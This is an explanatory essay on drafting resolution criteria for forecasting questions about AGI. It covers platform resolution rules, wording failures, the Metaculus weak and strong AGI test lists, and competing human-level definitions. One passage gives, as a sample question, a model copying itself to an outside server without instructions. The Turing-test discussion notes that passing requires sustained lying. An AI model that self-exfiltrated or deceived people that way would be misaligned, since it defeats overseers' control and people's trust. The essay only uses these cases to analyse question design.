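# Writing resolution criteria and judges' instructions for questions about AGI and AI catastrophe

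## What decides how a forecasting question resolves

A forecasting question is about an event that has not happened yet. Its author words it so that people can put a probability on the answer today and someone can check that answer later. Several websites host many such questions. Metaculus users state probabilities and earn points for accuracy, and Manifold users bet play money. On Kalshi, an exchange under US federal regulation, and Polymarket, which operates on a blockchain, traders use real money to buy contracts that pay one dollar if they turn out right and nothing if they turn out wrong. All four regularly have questions about artificial intelligence, including some about artificial general intelligence (AGI), for which there is no agreed test.

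A forecasting question needs a ruling on what happened, called its *resolution*, before anyone can score a forecast or pay a trader. Its *resolution criteria* state what must be true for each answer. The *resolver* is the person, panel, platform or computer program that applies the criteria. An event counts only if it meets the criteria as the resolver interprets them, so people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how the question should resolve.

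### The parts of a question

An invented example shows the usual parts.

| Part | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Tells forecasters the subject | Will an AI write a bestselling novel before 2030? |
| Resolution criteria | Set the conditions for each answer | Yes if a novel whose text an AI system wrote appears on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list before January 1, 2030; otherwise No |
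| Fine print | Covers definitions and odd cases | A person may supply the premise and correct typing errors, but may not write or rewrite sentences |
| Source | Tells the resolver where to look | The published list, and the publisher's statement of who wrote the book |
| Closing date | Ends forecasting | December 31, 2029 |
| Resolution date | Tells the resolver when to expect an answer | January 15, 2030 |
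| Resolver | Applies the criteria | The platform's staff |
| Possible outcomes | Limit what the resolver can rule | Yes, No, or void if the newspaper has stopped publishing the list |

A question's title has the least force in deciding how it resolves. Polymarket warns traders that the title only describes the question and that the rules define how it resolves. A summary of the rules can also mislead. Kalshi's *Rules Summary* directs readers to the full rules because the summary beside each market omits part of them. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, authors should keep the title and criteria consistent but may move "gory details" to the fine print.

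An author who names a source may want a forecast of what the source will publish, or may want the truth and be using the source as a convenient way to find it. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* gives an example of each. A question on when the World Health Organization will announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic is about the organization's behavior, while one on whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA is about the temperature. Metaculus assumes that authors want the true answer unless they stress otherwise. That assumption would matter for the novel if the newspaper left a book off its list because a machine had written it.

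Dates cause less trouble, but the resolution date on a Metaculus page is often a guess and isn't binding, so the criteria have to state the real deadline. A question also has an opening date, after which Metaculus strongly discourages edits because people have already forecast on the old wording. Many AI questions ask when something will happen, and these resolve to a date instead of Yes or No.

*Voiding* a question means ending it without an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Nobody gets a score in either case. Manifold voids a market by resolving it as N/A. Its resolvers can also choose a percentage, which *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends for events that only partly happened. For example, a resolver who judges the event three-quarters true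 can resolve the market at 75%.

### The clairvoyance test

Metaculus asks question writers to check each draft with a test it credits to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasters. A question passes if a clairvoyant who read it could say definitively whether its criteria had come true. Metaculus' guidelines list "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as one of the examples that fail.

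Suppose the clairvoyant watches every AI system until 2040 and sees one, trained to win a game, that hoards coins it never spends. Its makers did not ask for hoarding, but the reward they supplied encouraged it. Even with perfect knowledge of the system's behavior, the clairvoyant could not decide how the question resolves, because the question does not define "goal" or give a way to tell goals the makers supplied from other goals.

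The guidelines recommend replacing one large question with several narrow ones. For "Will the US decline as a world power?" Metaculus suggests asking about the country's rank by GDP, the dollar's place among reserve currencies and the ratio of public debt to GDP. Each is an *operational definition*, which replaces a vague term with observable conditions. An author could treat AI goals the same way by asking, for example, whether a developer will report by a given date that a model copied itself to an outside server without instructions to do so. The clairvoyant could answer that question, but the answer would tell the author much less than an answer to the original question about AI goals.

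A real resolver may be unable to answer a question that passes the test. If a company trained a system that met every condition of an AGI question and kept it in-house, a resolver with a web browser might not know about it, although the clairvoyant would. Resolvers also have limited time, and Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

The test also doesn't show whether the question measures what its author cared about. The *letter* of a question is the literal content of its criteria, and its *spirit* is the purpose for which someone asked it. In AI forecasting, that purpose is usually to learn about a *milestone*, an event such as the arrival of AGI, as distinct from the criteria chosen to detect it. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021), written for the research organization Rethink Priorities, illustrates the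 gap with a contract on the betting exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a test missile by a certain date, as confirmed by the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched one, but the department declined to confirm the details, calling them a matter of national security, and Tradesports resolved the contract as No.

Gil does not think the wording was obviously foolish, since Defense Department reports normally track launches. The traders seem to have bet as though the department would confirm any launch, so they lost money, but their prices still gave readers a decent forecast of the launch itself. If they had foreseen the department's silence, they would have been forecasting whether it would confirm a launch, and their prices would have told readers less about whether one would happen.

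### How wording fails

Two attempts to classify these failures are useful for AI questions. Parallel's *Best practices for question writing* lists six ways a question can go wrong, while Gil's coarser scheme has three overlapping types: ambiguous, misaligned and uncompelling. Parallel's page accompanies *The AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019), an open-source set of definitions that question writers can cite by version number, so that later changes to an entry don't alter questions already open. The dictionary defines a job as "automatable" once a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee with six months' training or less, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. By that definition, an elevator operator's job was automatable in 2019, but an ambulance driver's was not.

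The familiar problem is ambiguity, where a term has several reasonable meanings and the author has not chosen one. "Will a lab build AGI by 2030?" is ambiguous because of "AGI", which is one of Parallel's two examples of an ambiguous term. Ordinary words can also be ambiguous. Gil describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. When the time came, it was unclear what "regularly", "restaurant" or even "sell" meant, since one candidate was a company test kitchen that at first gave its food away. They had to bring in an arbiter, who made a ruling but was still not certain afterwards that it was correct.

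A question can be underspecified even when every word in it is clear, because a case may come up for which the author left no instruction. Parallel gives the example of a question that resolves Yes if an article in a reputable journal finds commercial speech recognition more accurate than human transcribers. If an article then finds the software better in some domains and worse in most, the resolver can't tell from the criteria how to resolve the question. The novel question has the same problem, since a publisher might refuse to disclose who wrote the book.

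A question resolves spuriously when an incidental event satisfies its literal wording. Parallel's AI example is "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?", which would resolve Yes if the US government took over Ford for reasons related to car manufacturing, because Ford had a self-driving research division. Another example, adapted from a real question of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research program, concerned a deadly incident in the South China Sea. The question was about conflict over disputed waters, but it would also have been satisfied if a warship had accidentally run down a fishing boat.

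A question with a trivial pathway may be judged correctly, but its answer depends on something uninteresting. One example asks when a program will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level without built-in knowledge of the game. When Parallel was writing, few people seemed interested in the yearly competition, so a sensible forecaster would mostly estimate whether anyone with money and skill would enter. The resulting probability would be very weak evidence of how hard the game is for a machine.

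The last failure is a clear test that measures the wrong thing, which Gil calls misalignment. For example, a model without the mathematical ability an exam is meant to test could score 90% because its developer trained it on the exam questions. The Ford case involved a freak event at the edge of the criteria, whereas here even the expected way of passing the test doesn't require reaching the milestone. People can also cause this mismatch deliberately, for money. Gil quotes an account of a Polymarket market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, counted as the change in his account's total. Someone tipped him a few hundred dollars during a live stream and offered more if he deleted tweets. He deleted many, and at least one trader made $30,000.

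Parallel also warns about badly chosen thresholds. A question about when machines will be able to do 100% of jobs may resolve decades later than one about 99.999%, because of a few odd occupations that nobody had in mind. The sixth failure it describes is a scoring problem, in which forecasters get the best score by misreporting their beliefs. The standard example is a question about the end of the world. Gil's uncompelling questions resolve without trouble, but too few people care to forecast them.

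Each condition added to remove ambiguity can also make a question's literal wording diverge from its intent. Gil suggests that where a good precise test looks out of reach, looser wording and a trusted arbiter may work better. Forecasters must then predict the arbiter's decision as well as the event. That may matter little when the arbiter is predictable, but it is harder to be confident that an arbiter will be predictable about AGI, because informed people disagree about what the word means.

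### Why AI milestones are hard to word

AI questions often stay open for many years, and both Gil and Metaculus observe that questions are harder to word the further ahead they are set to resolve. A news outlet named in the criteria may close, or an organization may change its methods or leadership so that its reports no longer track what the question's author wanted to know.

Tests of AI go out of date faster than most sources do. One of the sample questions Parallel published with the Dictionary is about a superhuman agent for the strategy game StarCraft, trained by 2025 on less than $10,000 of computing. In 2019 that was close to the frontier of research. If an author had made StarCraft the test for AGI, the question would still be perfectly resolvable in 2026, but readers would learn almost nothing about AGI from the answer.

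People with a stake in the answer can also influence how a question resolves. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that fell into dispute because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" peace. The word "general" in "artificial general intelligence" is no more precise. In AI, the interested parties include companies that run the tests and write the announcements. Kalshi bars anyone with inside information on an event, or any influence over its outcome, from trading the contract. This rule keeps an AI lab's employees out of markets on the lab's own results, but it doesn't stop the lab from wording its public statements with investors in mind.

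Metaculus advises against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, unless the words are formal or well-defined terms. It gives the example of a losing presidential candidate's concession, where public figures under pressure resort to vague phrases and forecasters argue over whether those phrases count. An executive asked whether the company has built AGI faces much the same pressure to be vague.

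### Who gives the ruling

On Metaculus, staff called Admins resolve questions. Question authors cannot resolve their own public questions, and neither can the site's elected volunteer moderators. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and tells Admins to follow the written text wherever a reasonable reading allows, because two careful readers should not get different scores for the same forecast. Admins may clarify an open question, but they weigh the harm to people who have already forecast. They can also reverse a mistaken resolution. For questions that might be among the top 1% in impact, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, which may be a single person, to decide the outcome.

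Manifold leaves the ruling to whoever created the market, so a trader in a market on AGI is betting partly on the creator's idea of AGI. Under Manifold's rules for moderators, they may resolve an obvious case if the creator has been inactive for two weeks or has ignored a message for a day. If the criteria are open to interpretation and the creator cannot be persuaded to rule, three moderators must all agree on a resolution, or the market resolves as N/A. Moderators may overturn a blatantly wrong resolution, but if the creator's reading is defensible, "even if poorly", they may only comment. A creator who profits from an ambiguous ruling generally gets a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious.

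Kalshi decides how its own markets resolve. According to its *Market Outcomes*, it bases each determination on the contract's rules and named source. An internal markets team makes the determination, according to Shepstone (2026) in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. Traders can ask for a market to settle but cannot force it to. The team is backed by an Outcome Review Committee, which under Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook has three members, at least two of them "Public Directors" of the exchange. Kalshi's standard contract terms let the exchange start a review "at its sole discretion". If missing data or another mishap makes the outcome impossible to determine, the exchange sets what it considers a fair split between the two sides, according to a filing with its federal regulator that amended its settlement rules.

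Polymarket resolves questions differently on its US and international sites. Polymarket Guide's *Oracles* explains that on the US site, the company's Markets Team checks the criteria and resolves the market. On the international site, the team writes the rules and issues clarifications, but rulings come from an outside system called UMA. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, anyone may dispute it, and repeated disputes go to a vote of holders of UMA's digital token. Polymarket promises that clarifications cannot change the fundamental intent of a question. Clarifications still strongly influence rulings, and Shepstone cites an analysis that found no case of UMA overruling one.

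The same question can resolve differently on two sites if their rules differ. Kalshi and Polymarket both ran markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. She appeared on stage, danced and seemed to mouth the lyrics. Kalshi, whose rules excluded "just dancing in the background", found the outcome ambiguous and settled at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket's rules relied partly on a consensus of credible reporting. Most major outlets described her as having performed, and Polymarket paid Yes holders the full dollar.

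## Defining AGI by a list of tests

The most direct way to make a question about AGI checkable is to define AGI as a single system that passes every test on a list. Two long-running Metaculus questions do this. Newspapers and researchers often quote the forecasts as predictions about AGI, but few readers see the tests that define it.

### The "weakly general AI" question

Question 3479, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened on January 18, 2020. It asks for the date on which someone will devise, test and publicly announce such a system. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) preserves an early copy of the full text. The question sets four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete, and a fifth condition requires a single system to pass all four.

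| Condition | Threshold in the early text |
|---|---|
| Turing test | "Reliably" pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
| Winograd schemas | 90% or more on a robust version, such as the Winogrande data set, where people also score at least 90% |
| SAT mathematics | The 75th percentile of that year's students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
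| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this Atari game from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play |
| One unified system | Integrated enough to explain its reasoning on a test problem, for example, or to report its progress during the game |

In a Turing test, judges hold typed conversations with people and machines and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize, a contest of this kind that has now ended, had a silver medal for a program that could pass as human in text. No program ever won that medal. The closest recent result is from March 2025, when researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, as Erika Johnson reports for the university system. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would have picked the machine about half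 the time, so these judges found it more convincing than the real people.

That is an impressive result on an easy version of the test. Traders commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market about a much stricter Turing test, noted that the conversations lasted only five minutes. One added that a judge can hold the machine to 50% by guessing at random, so a figure of 73% suggests that the judges were relying on misleading cues. The Metaculus text sets no minimum length for the conversations, and a resolver would have to decide whether five minutes with such judges is "of the type" that would have won the medal.

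A Winograd schema is a sentence in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" refers to the piano, but if "wide" is replaced with "narrow", "it" refers to the door. Researchers once hoped that a machine would need common sense to get these right. In a post summarized by Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, credited GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd condition and GPT-4 with meeting the SAT condition. School mathematics stopped being a serious obstacle long ago. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems.

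The limit on SAT exams in the training data was another obstacle, because a model could have answered every question correctly without anyone being able to show that it met the limit. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where old exams and practice papers are common, and they rarely publish a full list of the training data. By 2026, the question no longer included the limit.

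The remaining test is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game in which the player explores an underground maze of keys, ladders and traps. It is hard for a program that learns by trial and error because the player must make a long series of correct moves to score any points. A hundred hours of play at 60 frames a second is about 21.6 million frames, which is not much training for such a program, though it is a lot of play for a person.

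Andy Matuschak, a software designer writing when GPT-4 was new, saw a different difficulty for language models. He was fairly confident that a specially tuned version of GPT-4 could pass the other three tests, but thought it far too slow to play in real time. The wording may be looser than he assumed. It allows "the equivalent of" a given amount of real-time play, so a resolver could reasonably accept a run in which the game paused while the model computed its next move. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* guesses that an enlarged or modified version of an existing game-playing system could probably pass the game test.

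By September 2026 it had become hard to argue that AI couldn't learn an unfamiliar game from limited experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares that model with roughly 500 members of the public in a set of interactive environments. On 96% of levels, the model needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize counted actions, not seconds, so the result doesn't show that the model could time a jump over a rolling skull.

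It is easy to overlook the requirement that a single system pass every test. In Mollick's tally, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. A model from late 2026 could very probably pass all three, but someone would have to run the tests on that one model and publish the results. The word "unified" is also ambiguous. The author wanted to rule out a system "cobbled together" from specialized parts, but an AI agent can now write and train a small game-playing program, start it, and comment on its progress as it plays, and it is unclear whether the agent and the program count as one system or two.

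Metaculus still listed the question as open in mid-2026, with a median forecast of September 3, 2027. The question can resolve through either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from developers that an existing system meets the conditions. Companies may have little reason to provide either, because customers aren't asking for a chatbot that can finish Montezuma's Revenge, and a company that claimed to meet the conditions would invite an argument about whether it had built AGI.

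In the early text, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing settle any dispute by majority vote. The text also sets the resolution date as the first day on which the system "and its capabilities" are publicly described, even if the judgment that it qualifies comes later. If someone shows in 2028 that a model announced in 2026 can finish the game, the question could resolve to 2026, because the developer had already described the model, or to 2028, because nobody had described this capability before. That two-year gap is large given that the middle 50% of forecasts in mid-2026 spanned only about three years.

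### The stronger question and the long Turing tests

Metaculus' second question, number 5121, drops "weakly" from the title and raises every bar. A copy of its criteria in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that mirrors it, again requires one unified system and lists these tests:

- a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
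- assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent kit, from human-readable instructions
- at least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues
- at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting only the system's first answer

The exam questions and the programming exercises are easy by the standards of 2026, but the exam requirement applies to "every task", so a model fails if its score in any one subject is too low. If more than a quarter of the answer key for one subject were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would fail.

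The toy Ferrari test is the most likely to be passed last, since it needs a capable robot as well as a capable model. A system that could do every office job but couldn't assemble the car would leave the question open. In mid-2026 the question was still open, with a median forecast of November 8, 2030, more than three years later than the weak question's. The author and two experts can also resolve it directly by vote, without a demonstration, whereas in the weak question the vote only settles disputes.

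Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has written several of Metaculus' AI questions, uses a single demanding test in *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means at least two consecutive hours of conversation. "Informed" means the judges and the human participants all have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges try to unmask the machine while the human participants try to prove they are human. The median forecast was May 10, 2029 in one copy of the page.

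Barnett's definition of a pass is more lenient than this setting suggests. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans and one AI, the AI passes if half the judges name a human as their best guess for the impostor. It can therefore pass even if the other half correctly identify it, which is three times the one-in-six rate expected from random guessing.

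Manifold's market models its criteria on Barnett's question and a wager on the website Long Bets. The wager is between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a machine to pass a Turing test by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who doesn't. The market resolves to the year in which an AI system exists that is "capable of passing" a high-quality test, and its rules are "still in draft form". This standard is looser than Barnett's, which requires a published account of an actual test. It may need to be looser, because it isn't clear that anyone will run such a test. When a trader asked when the tests were planned for, another replied that there probably weren't any, though a third thought Long Bets would organize one in 2029.

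The same discussion raised a problem that more progress will not fix. Passing requires a machine to lie for two hours, so a developer that trains its models to be honest is training them to fail. An expert judge might expose the machine just by asking for something that commercial models refuse to provide, or the machine could give itself away by knowing too much. One trader defended this severity as deliberate, arguing that the test requires more than intelligence so that a pass leaves no doubt. On that view, a pass would be strong evidence of human-level ability, but the absence of a pass would be only weak evidence that machines lack it.

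### Waiting for the slowest test

A question that requires passing every test on a list resolves on the date of the last pass. The probability of meeting the whole list by a deadline therefore can't be higher than the probability of passing the least likely test by then, and it can be much lower. If each of four tests has an 80% chance of being passed and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Real tests are not independent, because a better model tends to do better on all of them, so the true figure would usually be between 41% and 80%.

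Once a system has passed three of a question's four tests, forecasters are predicting only when the fourth will be passed. Mollick made this argument about the weak AGI question on February 14, 2026, saying that three of its tests had been passed and only a classic Atari game remained. *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that in March he cited a post by Stefan Schubert to point out that forecasters now expected "weak AGI" later than they had before ChatGPT. Anyone who used the question to gauge AI progress would wrongly conclude that the field had gone backward over those years.

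Mollick's count is a little generous, since it relies on a five-minute Turing test and three separate models, but the point about the Atari game still holds. The date of "weakly general AI" now depends largely on whether someone with a good model is interested enough to spend a week on that 1984 game, much as the Angry Birds question depended on who entered the competition.

A defender of the question could reply that Montezuma's Revenge belongs on the list because it requires a model to learn by doing, while exams reward knowledge the model may have absorbed in training. Learning by doing is arguably closer to what people mean by "general". If so, the last remaining test was also the most informative. This reply is weaker now than it was in February, because ARC Prize's comparison measures the same kind of learning more directly. However, a resolver applying the 2020 list cannot count that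 comparison.

The game may not be the only thing holding the forecast back. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is a separate question with 62 forecasters. In one copy of the page, they estimated that AI would learn the game in under 30 minutes by April 29, 2026, which is earlier than the mid-2026 median for the full list. The two crowds may simply disagree, but a specialized game-playing program could satisfy the separate question without meeting the full list's requirement for a unified system.

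A question writer can avoid waiting for the slowest test by requiring most of the list instead of all of it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his criticism of the AI industry, has a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, on whether AI will be able to perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide. Marcus pays $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage pays $20,000 if it can't. Both agree that eight would be strong evidence of generality. If AI had an independent 80% chance of performing each task, it would have about an 11% chance of performing all ten and about a 68% chance of performing at least eight. Requiring only eight keeps two odd or neglected tasks from blocking a positive result, but the two tasks AI fails might be the important ones.

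### From the test to the milestone

The gap between a list of tests and the milestone it stands for can be written as a formula. Fix a deadline and let *p* be the probability that the milestone, in this case AGI in whatever sense the reader cares about, happens by then. Let *s* be the probability that the question resolves YES if the milestone happens, and *f* the probability that it resolves YES if the milestone does not. A YES can come about in only two ways. Either the milestone happens and the test detects it, with probability *s* × *p*, or the milestone does not happen and the question resolves YES anyway, with probability *f* × (1 − *p*). Adding the two gives

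P(YES) = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.30, *s* is 0.60 and *f* is 0.05, then P(YES) is 0.18 + 0.035 = 0.215.

| | Question resolves YES | Question resolves NO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the deadline | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| No AGI by the deadline | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

A perfectly calibrated crowd would forecast 21.5%. A reader who took that number for the probability of AGI would be 8.5 points too low, an error of more than a quarter of the true probability. If the true probability were 5%, the crowd would forecast 7.75%, about one and a half times the correct figure. With these values of *s* and *f*, the two errors cancel when *p* is about 11%, and the forecast is too high below that point and too low above it.

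A reader who has estimates of *s* and *f* can infer *p* from the forecast, since *p* = (P(YES) − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). The numbers above give 0.30. Someone who thinks the test is better, with *s* at 0.90, should infer from the same 21.5% forecast that AGI has a 19% chance. Someone who thinks it is worse, with *s* at 0.40, should infer 47%. Two careful readers can therefore draw very different conclusions about AGI even from a perfect forecast.

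Changes in a forecast are just as easy to misread. If *p* rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the forecast rises only from 21.5% to 32.5%. If *p* stays at 0.30 but a laboratory announces a project to run its models on old Atari games, which raises *s* to 0.90, the forecast rises to 30.5%, although nobody has learned anything about when AGI will arrive.

Even the final ruling leaves some doubt about whether AGI has arrived. In the table, it has arrived in 180 of the 215 futures that resolve YES (84%) and in 120 of the 785 that resolve NO (15%). Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is in effect a bet on how likely AGI is to have arrived given a YES resolution. Its creator worries that a rigid model that can't develop truly new abilities might satisfy question 5121, and will rule on whether the system that triggers the resolution deserves to be called AGI. The market gave a 76% chance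 that the ruling will be no. Only seven people had traded, so the figure shows little more than that some forecasters expect false alarms.

Others think that AGI, or a catastrophe, could come before any system passes the tests. Johnson describes four scholars at San Diego who concluded that current language models already amount to AGI by reasonable standards. If they are right, the weak question was still open after AGI had arrived. A contributor to *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts by a group of experienced forecasters, cares mainly about existential risk. This contributor objects to making AGI a first step in estimating that risk, because in some clear cases the catastrophe comes before any system has met the definition.

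### Checkable tests and unread fine print

Test lists still have advantages. Two people who disagree about whether a machine is intelligent can agree that it scored 91% on Winogrande. The resolver needs no theory of intelligence, and a company can't change a threshold by redefining a word in a press release. A demanding list also protects against systems that pass tests through tricks. If a system without general ability had a 30% chance of passing each of four tests, and these chances were independent, it would pass all four less than 1% of the time. In the formula, a long list reduces *f*, but it also reduces *s*.

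A list of tests still leaves room for discretion. The 2020 text contains the terms "reliably", "robust", "comparable" and "confident credible statement", and disputes go to a vote. On the stronger question, Metaculus' staff decide whether a Turing test was well designed. But the list confines judgment to smaller matters. A disagreement about whether one Turing test was long enough is easier to settle than one about the nature of general intelligence, and people who disagree with the ruling can at least see what it was based on.

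Critics also suspect that many forecasters read the title, think about AGI in general and enter a date without studying the conditions. They point out that forecasts moved sharply when new language models came out, even though those models did little to meet the Atari condition and could not be shown to meet the SAT condition while the limit on SAT exams was in force. If the critics are right, the number is an unknown mixture of two forecasts, one about AGI and one about the tests, and the formula can't separate them.

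Readers and writers do make this mistake. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote that weak general AI in Metaculus' sense should "perform all the tasks that a typical college graduate can easily perform". The question requires only a handful of such tasks, which is a far lower bar. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, which is about the same question, includes a two-hour Turing test among the question's conditions, but that test belongs to the stronger question.

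There is some evidence that forecasters are more careful. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which was based on the same Metaculus question, one trader bet on NO and gave the Atari game and unified system requirements as the reasons. The Metaculus median also suggests care. In late October 2025 it was October 17, 2027, and by mid-2026 it had come forward by only six weeks, even though models improved rapidly in that period. A crowd reacting to the general mood would probably have moved it further. Over the same months, the median for the stronger question came forward by more than two years, from June 2033 to November 2030, so these forecasters were evidently willing to update.

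Scoring should also push forecasters to read the fine print, since points depend on the criteria rather than the title. But that incentive is weak when the reward may be years away, and the question formally stays open until 2200. An easier remedy is to write a more literal title. "When will one AI system pass these four tests?" would attract fewer forecasters and headlines, but nobody would mistake the answer for a date for AGI.

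## What "human-level" has to specify

Question writers can compare AI with people rather than test it on exams or video games. "As good as humans" does not go out of date the way StarCraft did, and it is closer to what most readers want to know, since a machine that can do people's work could replace them. But the phrase leaves at least five choices open.

A hypothetical AI system for tax returns rarely makes a mistake, but it costs $300 per return, where an accountant charges $200, and it needs a clerk to sort the client's papers first. It has no customers, because the law requires a licensed accountant to prepare each return. Whether it counts as human-level at tax work depends on how the resolution criteria define the term.

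| Choice | Wording that gives Yes | Wording that gives No |
|---|---|---|
| Which people | As good as a typical adult | As good as the best tax specialists |
| Which tasks | Filling in the return | The whole job, including getting clients to find missing receipts |
| Cost and speed | At any price | For no more than an accountant charges |
| Help | With a clerk to prepare the papers | Unaided |
| Ability or use | Could do the work | Does the work for paying clients |

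The system is the same in both columns, so a question that leaves these choices open fails the clairvoyance test.

### How existing definitions make the choices

OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Humans" could mean average adults, average people in the job or the best people in it. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates these standards. An "Emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a "Competent" one reaches the median of skilled adults on most of them. Higher levels require the 90th percentile, then the 99th, then performance no human can match. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a single standard, the well-educated adult. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses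 a much higher standard for "powerful AI", which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields (quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more detailed standard. It surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an outstanding forecasting record, and defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. No human meets this standard, because nobody is among the best tenth of lawyers, actuaries and film editors at once. The system is compared with professionals in 2025. Without a fixed year, the bar would rise as people got better AI tools, and a system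 might never outperform a professional who was using a copy of it.

The charter's "most economically valuable work" could mean more than half of all tasks, hours or wages, and may or may not include physical work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives two definitions from AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, which cover every task or occupation instead of most. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists once machines can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Respondents had to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. "Every" is clear, but it means one unusual task can delay the milestone, as the Atari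 game does on Metaculus.

Changing "all" to "virtually all" removes that problem but makes the criterion vague again. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a milestone called Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it in one place as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and in another as AI that can automate all white-collar work. A system that outdid the top experts at 97% of tasks and failed at the rest might meet the first description but not the second. A reader of the group's blog complained that nobody had operationalized "virtually".

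The Forecasting Research Institute's page has a similar slip. A footnote describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, but the question requires only the 90th percentile. If traders had money on the question, both sides of a dispute could cite the page in their favor.

Limits on cost differ by orders of magnitude. If a person is paid $40 for an hour's work, HLMI requires a machine that does the same work for less than $40. The Forecasting Research Institute's question allows a running cost of up to $200, and Parallel's definition of an automatable job allows $400,000. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among the ten abilities they measure, but the other definitions don't mention it, so a cheap system that took a month to do an hour's work could arguably qualify under them.

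Help from software is easy to overlook. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software for running the test and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. A question with a 90% threshold would have resolved differently depending on which software was used.

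The humans in the comparison can have help too, and the AI Futures Project's other main milestone rules out help on both sides. Its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is reached, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

The last choice is between ability and use. AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and FAOL requires only that someone could build the machines, not that they exist. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a system that is on sale. The AI Futures Project's milestones often depend on what a company would prefer. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the Automated Coder milestone arrives when the top AI company, if it had to choose, would rather give up its human programmers than AI for coding.

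This kind of preference combines quality, cost and speed, but a resolver can't observe it unless the company acts on it. The project's reader suggested comparing the company's spending on AI with its payroll, because labor laws make layoffs a poor measure. A resolver could make this comparison if companies published the figures, though high spending might only mean that the AI is expensive.

The table sets out the short form of each definition.

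| Definition | People | Work | Cost limit | Ability or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | None | Unclear |
| HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Less than the workers | Ability |
| FAOL | Human workers | Every occupation | Less than the workers | Ability, including machines not yet built |
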